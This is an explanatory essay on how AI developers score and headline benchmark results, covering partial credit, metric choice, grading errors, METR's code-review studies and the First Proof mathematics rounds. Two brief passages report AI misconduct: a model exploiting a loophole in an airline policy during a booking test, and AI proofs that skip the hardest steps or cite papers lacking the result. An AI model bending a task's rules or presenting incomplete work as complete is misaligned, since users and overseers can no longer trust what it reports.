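# How AI Developers Report Near-Miss Errors and Choose Headline Scores

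## From a model's answers to a public claim about its ability

AI developers report what their models can do mainly through test scores. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A company that releases a new model normally publishes its scores on several benchmarks, often with a few samples of the model's work, and puts one or two scores at the top of the announcement. Journalists then report those scores, buyers consider them when choosing products, and regulators record them in their files.

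A capability claim is a public statement that a model can do a kind of task at a stated level. Some claims are narrow ("solves 62% of the problems on this test") and others are broad ("works like an expert engineer"). Broad claims need more support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies validity theory, the study of what one may conclude from a test score, to machine learning. It argues that more abstract conclusions require stronger conditions for a score to support them, and that there are more chances for one of those conditions to fail.

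Developers sometimes give wrong answers partial credit, and they sometimes choose which score to feature after seeing the results. Both practices have honest uses, since a wrong answer can include correct working and someone has to choose a headline score. But either can overstate a model's competence by making a middling result look impressive, even when every reported figure is accurate. The easiest way to see how is to follow a single test from start to finish.

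### One test, three scores

In this invented example, a company tests its new model on 100 engineering calculations. Each question has one number as its answer. An answer passes if it lies within 1% of the reference value, a tolerance chosen by the people who wrote the test.

The company's test team then writes the prompt and decides whether the model may run code, how long it may work and whether it may retry after an error. The software that carries out these decisions is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness, which gives the model tools and lets it act.

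The harness can matter as much as the model. CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the benchmark team, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points better in the team's harness than in Claude Code, so neither harness was better for both models. Tools alone can account for a gap of this size. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on one engineering benchmark when the experimenters removed its tools.

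In the invented test, the team lets the model run code and gives it one attempt per question (allowing several would measure something different). The model's answer is within 1% of the reference value on 62 questions, off by between 1% and 5% on 24, by between 5% and 10% on 4, and by more than 10% on 7. The remaining 3 questions have no answer because the harness crashed.

Because of those crashes, the team must decide what to count in the denominator, the number of attempts by which it divides the model's successes. If the crashes count as failures, the model's score is 62 out of 100, or 62%. If the team drops them, the score is 62 out of 97, or 64%. Dropping them can be reasonable, since the fault may lie in the software and not in the model. Real developers face the same problem. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems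 in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

If the team keeps all 100, it still needs a metric, which is a rule for turning the marked answers into one figure. Three such rules are easy to defend.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
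|---|---|---|
| One mark for an answer within 1%, nothing otherwise | 62 | 62% |
| As above, plus half a mark for an answer within 5% and a quarter for one within 10% | 62 + (24 × ½) + (4 × ¼) | 75% |
| One mark for any answer within 10% ("correct or nearly correct") | 62 + 24 + 4 | 90% |

The first figure is the strict score, the share of tasks passed in full. The other two depend on the 28 near misses, answers that fail the test's stated standard but come close to passing by some measure. The team also has to choose that measure. If it had set the outer limit at 5%, there would be 24 near misses and the bottom figure would be 86%.

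The 75% is the oddest of the three scores because it is an average mark, not the share of questions the model got right. The 90% is the share of questions answered correctly, but by a looser standard than the test's own. Whether an answer that is 8% off deserves any credit depends on what the user needs it for.

### From the table to the newspaper

The company now writes its system card (some developers call it a model card), which it publishes with the model to describe the tests, results and risks. Suppose the company is conscientious and prints all three figures, each with its rule. Convention does not require it to do so. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original model-card template, from 2019, does not prescribe how to link each capability to its benchmark, prompts and metric.

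The launch team reads the card and picks the headline metric, the score that goes first in an announcement, chart or abstract. Nobody had decided beforehand which of the three scores to use. The team picks 90% and writes, accurately, that the model's answers were "correct or nearly correct on 90% of engineering calculations". A designer shortens this to "Engineering, 90%" to fit the chart. A reporter on a tight deadline then writes that the model solves nine in ten engineering problems, which is false because the 90% includes answers that were only nearly correct.

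A real benchmark shows the same spread. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its earlier program to meet a new specification. Under the strict rule, the program must pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An "isolated" rule leaves out the earlier tests, and a "core" rule counts only the tests of behavior that the specification states or shows. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%) under the strict rule, 55 (28.1%) under the isolated rule and 131 (66.8%) under the core rule.

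All of these rules are legitimate. Under the strict rule, an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, even where the new code partly works. The isolated score is meant to separate earlier mistakes from problems in the new code. Orlanski and colleagues also fix the denominator, so a checkpoint the agent never reached counts as unsolved, and they report the strict score in their abstract.

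The choice of scoring rule determines which model can claim first place. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra has the best strict score (16.3%), OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol has the best isolated score (32.1%), and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has the best core score (74.0%). Astra leads each of the other two models by only four checkpoints on the strict score.

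### Near misses, grading errors and lucky passes

Some answers that look like near misses are right. A grading error occurs when an answer meets the task's standard but the grader, whether a program, a person or another model, marks it wrong. Anthropic reports that CORE-Bench's grader penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The benchmark's makers reviewed the disputed cases by hand, gave Opus 4.5 full credit on eight tasks and removed a ninth that nobody could reproduce any longer. The model's score rose from 78% to 95%.

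Errors of this sort can be common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, drawn from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject working solutions. This rate is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark because OpenAI audited problems that were likely to be faulty, but even 82 faulty problems are enough to limit a strong model's score.

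To tell a grading error from a near miss, one has to compare the answer with the task itself and ignore the grader's verdict. Suppose two of the 28 near misses in the invented test are exactly right, and were marked wrong because the reference solution used a badly rounded constant. The strict score should then rise to 64%, with the other 26 still counted as wrong, however close they are.

A grading error is not always easy to tell from a model's mistake. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, got the customer a better result. Whether that was a grading error depends on whether the task was to apply the policy as intended or to help the customer, a question the test's designers had presumably not considered.

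A lucky pass is the opposite case, a right answer reached by faulty work. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases from the output of a small mathematical model. In one, the model wrongly calculates *x* as −5 instead of 5, but the question is about the absolute value of *x*, so the final answer is correct. In another, after some confused steps, the model abruptly writes the correct value, 1003, with no derivation. A grader that compares only final numbers gives both full marks. Even the 62% in the invented test could therefore include lucky passes. If three of those answers were lucky, the model did sound work on 59 questions, and a buyer who plans to change the inputs and run similar calculations would care about that lower number.

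### Overstating without lying

A claim about a model's ability is overstated if it leads readers to expect more than the evidence supports. An outsider can detect this by comparing the claim with the results. Detecting a lie, however, requires knowing what somebody believed, because lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), an audit of published AI rankings, judges only whether a published margin could have come from hidden selection among models. It makes no claim about whether any company did the selecting.

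Much overstatement comes from small steps that each look reasonable. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case. The developers of Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of them software-repair tasks similar to SWE-bench. In their summary, they claimed "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". An unconnected blog then cited the model's 67% on SWE-bench, against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as a sign that Chinese models were "winning".

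Experiments by Shibaev and colleagues suggest that such a summary can go far beyond its evidence. They took publicly available models that other groups had trained further on SWE-bench-style repairs and tested them on different tasks, such as writing or completing a function, in Django, the software project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The extra training brought little or no gain on these tasks. The researchers do accept that a large and consistent gap between two models on a benchmark is often a reasonable shorthand for a difference in ability.

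A true score can also mislead readers about how useful a model is. The evaluation group METR had maintainers of software projects review AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so METR does not call this a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Still, a reader who takes a 60% score to mean that the model resolves 60% of issues may be expecting too much.

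Readers often lack the information they need to check a claim. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of them. Evaluators nearly always recorded the type of score, so the missing information concerns how they ran the test more than what they called the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most readers have no second score for comparison.

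None of this shows that developers' figures are generally false. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, match those from independent runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmarks that leading developers publicize with benchmarks they do not, and found no statistically significant evidence of tuning for tests or strategic reporting. Because it compared different benchmarks, it would not readily detect a choice among three scoring rules on the same benchmark.

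Developers make these choices under ordinary commercial pressures. A high score helps sell the product, reassures investors and answers a rival's recent announcement. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds prestige, citations and public trust to the rewards, and argues that normal, individually defensible practices can cause harm without explicit wrongdoing by anyone. Branford and Kraft also think that some conduct in the field is less innocent.

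By their account, the people who rely on the scores include researchers, engineers choosing a model, operators and regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists. They do not all need the same number. An engineering firm that reads "90%" and uses the invented model for calculations with a 1% tolerance will expect 10 failures in every 100 jobs but get 38.

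## When partial credit for a wrong answer is sound

A developer that gives half a mark for a near miss is treating the answer as close, which can mean three things. The answer may differ only slightly from the right one, as 104 does from 100. It may come from a sound method with one faulty step. Or it may be easy to correct. In schoolwork the three tend to go together. A pupil who writes 104 for 100 has probably understood the method, and the teacher can fix the slip in a second. In work that other people rely on, an answer is often close in some of these senses but not all.

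### A dose, a program and an essay

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of infusion pumps in a neonatal intensive care unit, includes a case involving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The prescription was for 0.03 millilitres an hour, but somebody programmed the pump for 0.3, ten times the intended rate. The figures differ by a single zero, and the method was sound until someone entered the number. The error takes only a moment to correct if somebody notices it in time, but nobody can take back a drug that has already reached the patient.

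A percentage measures the distance between two doses better than a count of differing characters does, but someone has to decide how large a percentage is tolerable. Roumeliotis, Pullenayegum and colleagues (2020), in *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care*, put that question to a panel of 44 Canadian physicians, pharmacists and nurses in a three-round survey. For most drugs and situations, the panel set the threshold for an error at 10% outside the recommended range. For an overdose of an anticoagulant such as heparin, in a patient who had already bled because of heparin, it chose 1%. The panel also agreed that an overdose is definitely an error even if someone intercepts it before it reaches the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that with some drugs a small difference in dose can be life-threatening.

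A flawed method can also produce a numerically close answer. MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, accepts any answer within 5% of the reference value. The model has to find the patient's values in a case description, recall the formula and do the arithmetic. According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, an error at any of these steps carries through to the final answer. That answer can still fall within the 5% tolerance, however. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and had a language model check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer in turn, passing an answer only if all four were right. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that fall may reflect a stricter arithmetic check, because Wang and colleagues also replaced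 the 5% tolerance with one based on rounding. But they also found that the benchmark had accepted answers based on wrong formulas or misread values.

The program comes from METR's *Research Update* (2025). An AI agent had to make Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data, accept type aliases (alternative names for existing data types). The agent's code handled ordinary aliases correctly but ignored any special rule a user had registered for an alias, so it failed the last two of the project's tests. The approach was right, and the missing check takes a few lines. METR estimated that fixing the whole contribution, which also lacked documentation and adequate tests of its own, would take 20 minutes. The fault would give wrong data only to users who rely on special rules.

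The share of tests passed would be a poor guide to that difference. A login page might pass nineteen tests and fail only the one that checks the password. OpenAI notes that tests written to check one particular change can be too strict. A program that fails only for that reason deserves full credit, because the error is in the grading.

Suppose an essay on the Great Depression dates the Wall Street crash to October 1930 instead of October 1929. If the essay is about unemployment in the following decade, its argument still holds. If it argues that President Hoover's signing of the Smoot–Hawley tariff in June 1930 caused the crash, the same one-year error hides a flaw that defeats the argument, and the essay has to be rewritten because the crash came before the signing.

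Even the first essay is easy to repair only for a reader who can tell which date is wrong, as a historian can at once. A student who knows only that one of the forty dates is false may have to look them all up, and a student who doesn't know that will probably repeat the mistake. The effort of repair therefore includes finding the error, which depends on the reader as much as on the answer. Of these measures, repair effort is the closest to what a user cares about, but it is also the hardest to reduce to a fixed rule.

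### Why 90% of the tokens can mean 35% of the answers

The best-known case for partial credit arose from a dispute about forecasting. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared without warning in larger ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such jumps raised the possibility that dangerous abilities could appear just as suddenly.

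Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that an error in one token makes an error in the others no more or less likely. The chance that the whole answer is right, called exact match, is then

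*p* × *p* × … × *p* (*L* times) = *p*^*L*

The average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, the model gets 90% of its tokens right and makes one mistake per answer on average. Its exact match is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For other values of *p*, ten-token answers give these scores:

| Tokens right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
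| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

A forecaster who tests the 50% model and the 70% model on a hundred questions will probably see exact-match scores of about 0% and 3%, and may conclude that neither can do the task, even though their token scores differ by 20 points. Token scores like the 90% can therefore help to forecast progress, because they change during the long stretch in which exact match stays near zero. The 35% describes the model's present usefulness to anyone who needs the whole answer, such as someone making a bank transfer, which will not arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong.

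Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, scoring the same answers with different metrics. Performance on the longer answers jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the small models showed a little accuracy under exact match. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one list, drawn from a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced a jump on purpose in a network that reconstructs images, by counting only the reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

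At high accuracy, the strict score shows progress more clearly than partial credit does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies the same formula to tasks with many steps. A model with accuracy *p* per step has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A chart of accuracy per step would show this tenfold gain as a rise of 0.9 percentage points, which would look like stagnation.

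Whether the gain matters depends on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants each short piece to be right, so further improvement matters less as success nears 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest possible task within some tolerance for error, and keeps benefiting from better models. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people judge answers by a threshold.

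The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that accuracy fell as the task went on. It fell further when the record of earlier turns contained mistakes, though not for models that reason before answering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also finds that steps a model can do become harder inside a longer task.

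A reader cannot work out the strict score from the partial one unless token errors are independent. If 90% of the tokens in a set of ten-token answers are right, exact match can be anywhere from zero to 90%. It is zero if every answer contains exactly one wrong token, and 90% if one answer in ten is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. Independent errors would give about 35%.

### What later work did to the argument

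The evidence since then supports a weaker version of the claim. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported three tasks on which the jumps remained under metrics that award partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues used simulations to argue that two of these metrics fall sharply when the token error rate rises only slightly. A metric can evidently award partial credit without rising smoothly.

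A smooth metric can have the opposite fault and reward a change that has little to do with ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, which is half the error, even though neither model uses the question.

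That paper also found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting points and found that the results clustered into two groups, again under a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

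The criticisms of token edit distance matter more for partial credit. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong, though it is off by 7,000 from the correct answer, 9724. Token edit distance also does not always predict later success, which a forecaster might care about more than the size of the error. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match.

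Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that forecasting accuracy on multiple-choice tests requires predicting the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A steady rise in the right option's probability is not enough to predict accuracy, because a wrong option's probability may be rising too. So a developer who defends partial credit as an aid to forecasting needs evidence that it forecasts well on the task in question.

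### When the pass is itself a near miss

METR's 2025 comparison shows that an answer can pass a strict automatic test and still fall short of what the user needs, even though the strict score has served as the reliable figure so far.

METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three came from Hypothesis. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, 1.3 hours on average. METR did not show the agent the tests that the human authors had written, and the agent's code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

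METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and asked whether a maintainer could merge the code into the project without substantial further work. Four of the 15 runs had passed every test, but none of those four was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the human-written tests had missed.

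The reviewers estimated that the four passing contributions needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the original work had taken, and at least 15 minutes each. The average across all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the eleven that failed. If these estimates are right, even the failures had done a useful part of the job and would earn some credit under a rule that rewarded work saved. However, the reviewers could see the human solution, so they could find faults more easily than a maintainer starting with only the agent's code. METR calls the estimates rough and subjective.

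Other reasons for caution are that the sample is tiny, both projects have unusually high standards, the agent was basic, and METR's staff stood in for maintainers. In its 2026 follow-up, METR recruited four real maintainers, who reviewed patches (sets of code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Of 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, the maintainers accepted only 68%, but on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

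A human expert's yes-or-no verdict is noisy, and the partial rating seems to give a fairer picture of the human work. METR therefore tried a looser rule, which passed a patch if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and applied it to both people and models. Giving credit for near misses was reasonable here, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they had on the automatic tests.

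### From "close" to "nearly competent"

Announcements and product demonstrations often suggest that a model whose answer was close is nearly competent. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. By some measure, the model's answer fell only slightly short of the standard.
2. A small shortfall on that measure means a small loss to the user.
3. The model came close through an ability that it will show again on similar tasks.
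4. What the model still lacks is small and easy to supply.
5. Therefore, the model is nearly competent at the task.

Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, because almost any wrong answer is close by some measure. The norepinephrine error, for example, is close if one counts digits. Whether partial credit is sound therefore depends on premise 2, which is false for that infusion and true for the essay about unemployment. The size of the error doesn't distinguish the two cases, so one has to know what the answer is for.

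One answer is not enough to support premise 3. A model that writes 2724 for 9724 may have added correctly and slipped on one digit, or it may have produced a plausible-looking number. The model's working may show which happened, which is one reason graders of flawed mathematical proofs are better placed than graders of bare numbers. Otherwise, graders need the model's answers to many similar questions. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many of GPT-4o's answers would fail premise 3 even though they passed the benchmark.

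Premise 4 is ambiguous about who will supply what is missing. If the user will do it today, the premise is about how much work the repair takes, and METR's 26 minutes are the right sort of evidence. If the developer will do it in the next model, the premise is a forecast, which can be wrong in either direction. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one standard account of how training scales, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Developers also improve their algorithms and data, so the actual increase may be far smaller, but a small remaining gap is not necessarily easy to close.

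The conclusion is ambiguous in the same way. "Nearly competent" may mean that the model is useful now to someone who will check its work, or that a later model will probably manage alone. A buyer may well take it to mean that the present model can almost be trusted alone, which neither reading of premise 4 supports.

### Conditions for fair partial credit

Partial credit can still be legitimate. In the invented engineering test, 24 answers were off by between 1% and 5%. If the firm only wants to choose between rough designs, and 5% is accurate enough for that, those answers are useful, and a score that counts them as worthless would understate the model's value to the firm. The difficulties above suggest four conditions under which partial credit is fair.

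The developer should set the rule before seeing the results. Nearly every error is small on some measure, so a developer who chooses the measure afterwards can pick one that makes premise 1 true. The cutoff can be chosen the same way. Moving the outer limit from 5% to 10% raised the invented model's loosest score from 86% to 90%, and a team that knew how large the errors were could have picked 10% for that reason.

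A measure of closeness should reflect how much the error harms the user. A fixed 5% band would accept a heparin overdose that the Canadian panel called an error, and would reject an estimate that is good enough for a rough design. The limits may need to differ between tasks, and between answers that are too high and too low. The measure should also count the time needed to find a fault. If the model flags a wrong answer as uncertain, that may help the user find the fault, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. If the purpose is to forecast progress, the partial score should predict later strict scores, which token edit distance failed to do for unscrambled words.

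Developers should score every model by the same rule. Suppose a rival passes 68 of the 100 engineering questions outright and comes within 10% on another 27. The rival is ahead under both rules, by 68% to 62% under the strict one and 95% to 90% under the loose one. But if the company prints its own 90% beside the rival's published 68%, it appears to lead by 22 points. Human baselines should be scored by the same rule too. If METR had judged the human patches by "progress" and the AI patches by acceptance, part of the gap between them would have come from the difference in rules.

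Finally, developers should report the strict score beside the partial one, in the same chart or sentence. In the ten-token example, the same partial score is compatible with strict scores from zero to 90%, so readers cannot work out the strict score from the partial one. Reporting both also lets readers choose the score that fits their needs. The strict standard must itself be sensible. If passing the tests is not enough for the user, as METR found with its 15 contributions, the developer should report that too.

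A developer might object that these conditions would throw away the most useful information in a test. Engineers learn why a model fails by studying its wrong answers, and they cannot list every interesting kind of error in advance. Wang and colleagues had to look inside the answers to show which step of a calculation failed first. METR learned more from its five categories of fault than from the finding that no contribution was ready to merge. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored claimed abilities under different metrics after others had reported them, so a ban on measures chosen after the results are known would have ruled out their argument.

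A developer may study its model's errors in any way it likes and publish what it finds, such as how many answers had the wrong formula, how many were within 5%, and how long the repairs took. The four conditions apply only when it turns those findings into marks and offers the total as evidence of what the model can do. For example, a developer can write "The model passed 62 questions, and 24 of its errors were smaller than 5%" without giving any credit for those errors.

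This does not fully answer the objection. A measure discovered after the test may be better than the official one, which gives the developer good reason to want to use it. The developer can adopt the new measure for the next test, on questions the model has not yet answered. That takes time and new questions, which may be expensive if experts have to write and mark them.

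## Nearly correct proofs and partly solved problems

In February, June and October 2026, a project called First Proof set AI systems ten research problems that its contributors had solved but not published. The organizers, all university mathematicians, found new problems for every round and changed the marking each time.

The steps of a proof are written out, so a grader can find the one that fails and judge what it would take to fix it. But a proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion until someone replaces that step, which may take an afternoon or may be impossible.

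### February: OpenAI marks its own proofs

In the informal first round, 11 mathematicians published ten lemmas (minor theorems used as steps towards larger results) on February 5 and gave anyone interested about a week to prove them. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers had no funding or formal grading, only a message board for discussion. They also tried some AI models themselves. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models wrote confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed.

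OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published its attempts on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the figure to "at least five". It had thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

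To its credit, OpenAI published all ten attempts, so readers knew the total from the start. It also described the six proofs as likely, but not certain, to be correct, and it corrected itself within a week. One of the six was wrong, which gives some idea of how hard it is to recognize a near miss in a long argument.

OpenAI also disclosed how people had helped. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they presented the attempt that people judged best out of a few. The model was still in training during this work. According to one OpenAI researcher, an early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three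 more.

So "five of ten" is the best result from several versions of a model, with repeated attempts, occasional hints and human selection. An outsider cannot tell how much the help mattered. A request to clarify a step may only improve the prose, or it may alert the model to a gap in the proof. First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical input, and OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as it would like in a properly controlled evaluation. A mathematician who plans to work with the model this way might still find the assisted score more useful.

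Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gives a higher estimate in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He thinks all the models combined solved "maybe eight" problems, while producing thousands of pages of garbage.

### June: would the repair need checking?

The organizers ran the systems themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten problems, with no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a harness called ProofCouncil had a technical fault on problem 6.

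About 30 specialist referees graded the solutions, which carried animal names (Ocelot, Badger, Marmot) instead of the systems' names. At least two referees read each solution and gave it one of four grades. The editors, who knew which system was which, then settled on a single verdict for each and published it with the referees' reports and their own reasoning.

| Grade | What the referee found | Result |
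|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Disagreements about style only | Pass |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Pass |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to address | Fail |
| Reject | A strategy with no clear way to save it | Fail |

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them that a proof with an error or a gap needed minor revisions if the referee was so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

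This test measures closeness better than most because it depends on what remains in doubt rather than on how much of the proof is right. A theorem is as good as proved if any specialist could fill the gap, but if the repair would itself need a referee, nobody yet knows whether there is a proof. The test also specifies who will do the repair.

Grading still leaves room for judgment. Some answers were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system, ProofCouncil, a score of "six or seven" and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a score of four to five.

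Abouzaid and colleagues count seven of the ten problems as ones on which at least one system passed. On two more, at least one solution needed major revisions, and on the last, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The organizers reported the seven and mentioned the two separately, although it would have been accurate to say that AI had solved or nearly solved nine of the ten. Nature's coverage was more negative, reporting that the models had not lived up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians.

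The referees' comments give a reason not to give credit for completing most of a proof. The AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and skip quickly over the hardest steps. Some appealed to "standard arguments" at the decisive point, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A model that writes nine sound pages but skips the hardest step on the tenth may have solved none of the problem.

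Passing results also need interpretation. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had spent about four years, off and on, proving a closely related conjecture about paper Möbius bands. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might work for years. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof. Several of the solutions borrowed his wording, and even his labels, without citing him. The proofs were correct and deserved to pass, since the editors had ruled that bad citations would not cause a correct proof to fail. But a company that advertised them as solving a problem that could take an expert years would be overstating the result. On problem 5, by contrast, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees.

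### October: seven, nine or ten out of ten

In October the organizers scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. They scored exposition and attribution separately. Five systems took part. The batch report counts a solution as correct if it scores 0.5 or more, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which gives the report's count of correct solutions for each system. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system ran on.

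| System | Models it used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (submitted 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof's announcement (2026) gives the same scores for GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil. It adds that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition. Three headlines are therefore true of the same test: GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, the best AI system solved nine, and AI solved all ten.

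For a mathematician who subscribes to one model, the score of seven out of ten is the more relevant one. That run cost $36 for all ten problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, but its run cost $1,888, about fifty times as much, and it is a harness that uses models from three companies. None of those companies could fairly present the nine as its own model's score. A harness also doesn't always help. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone.

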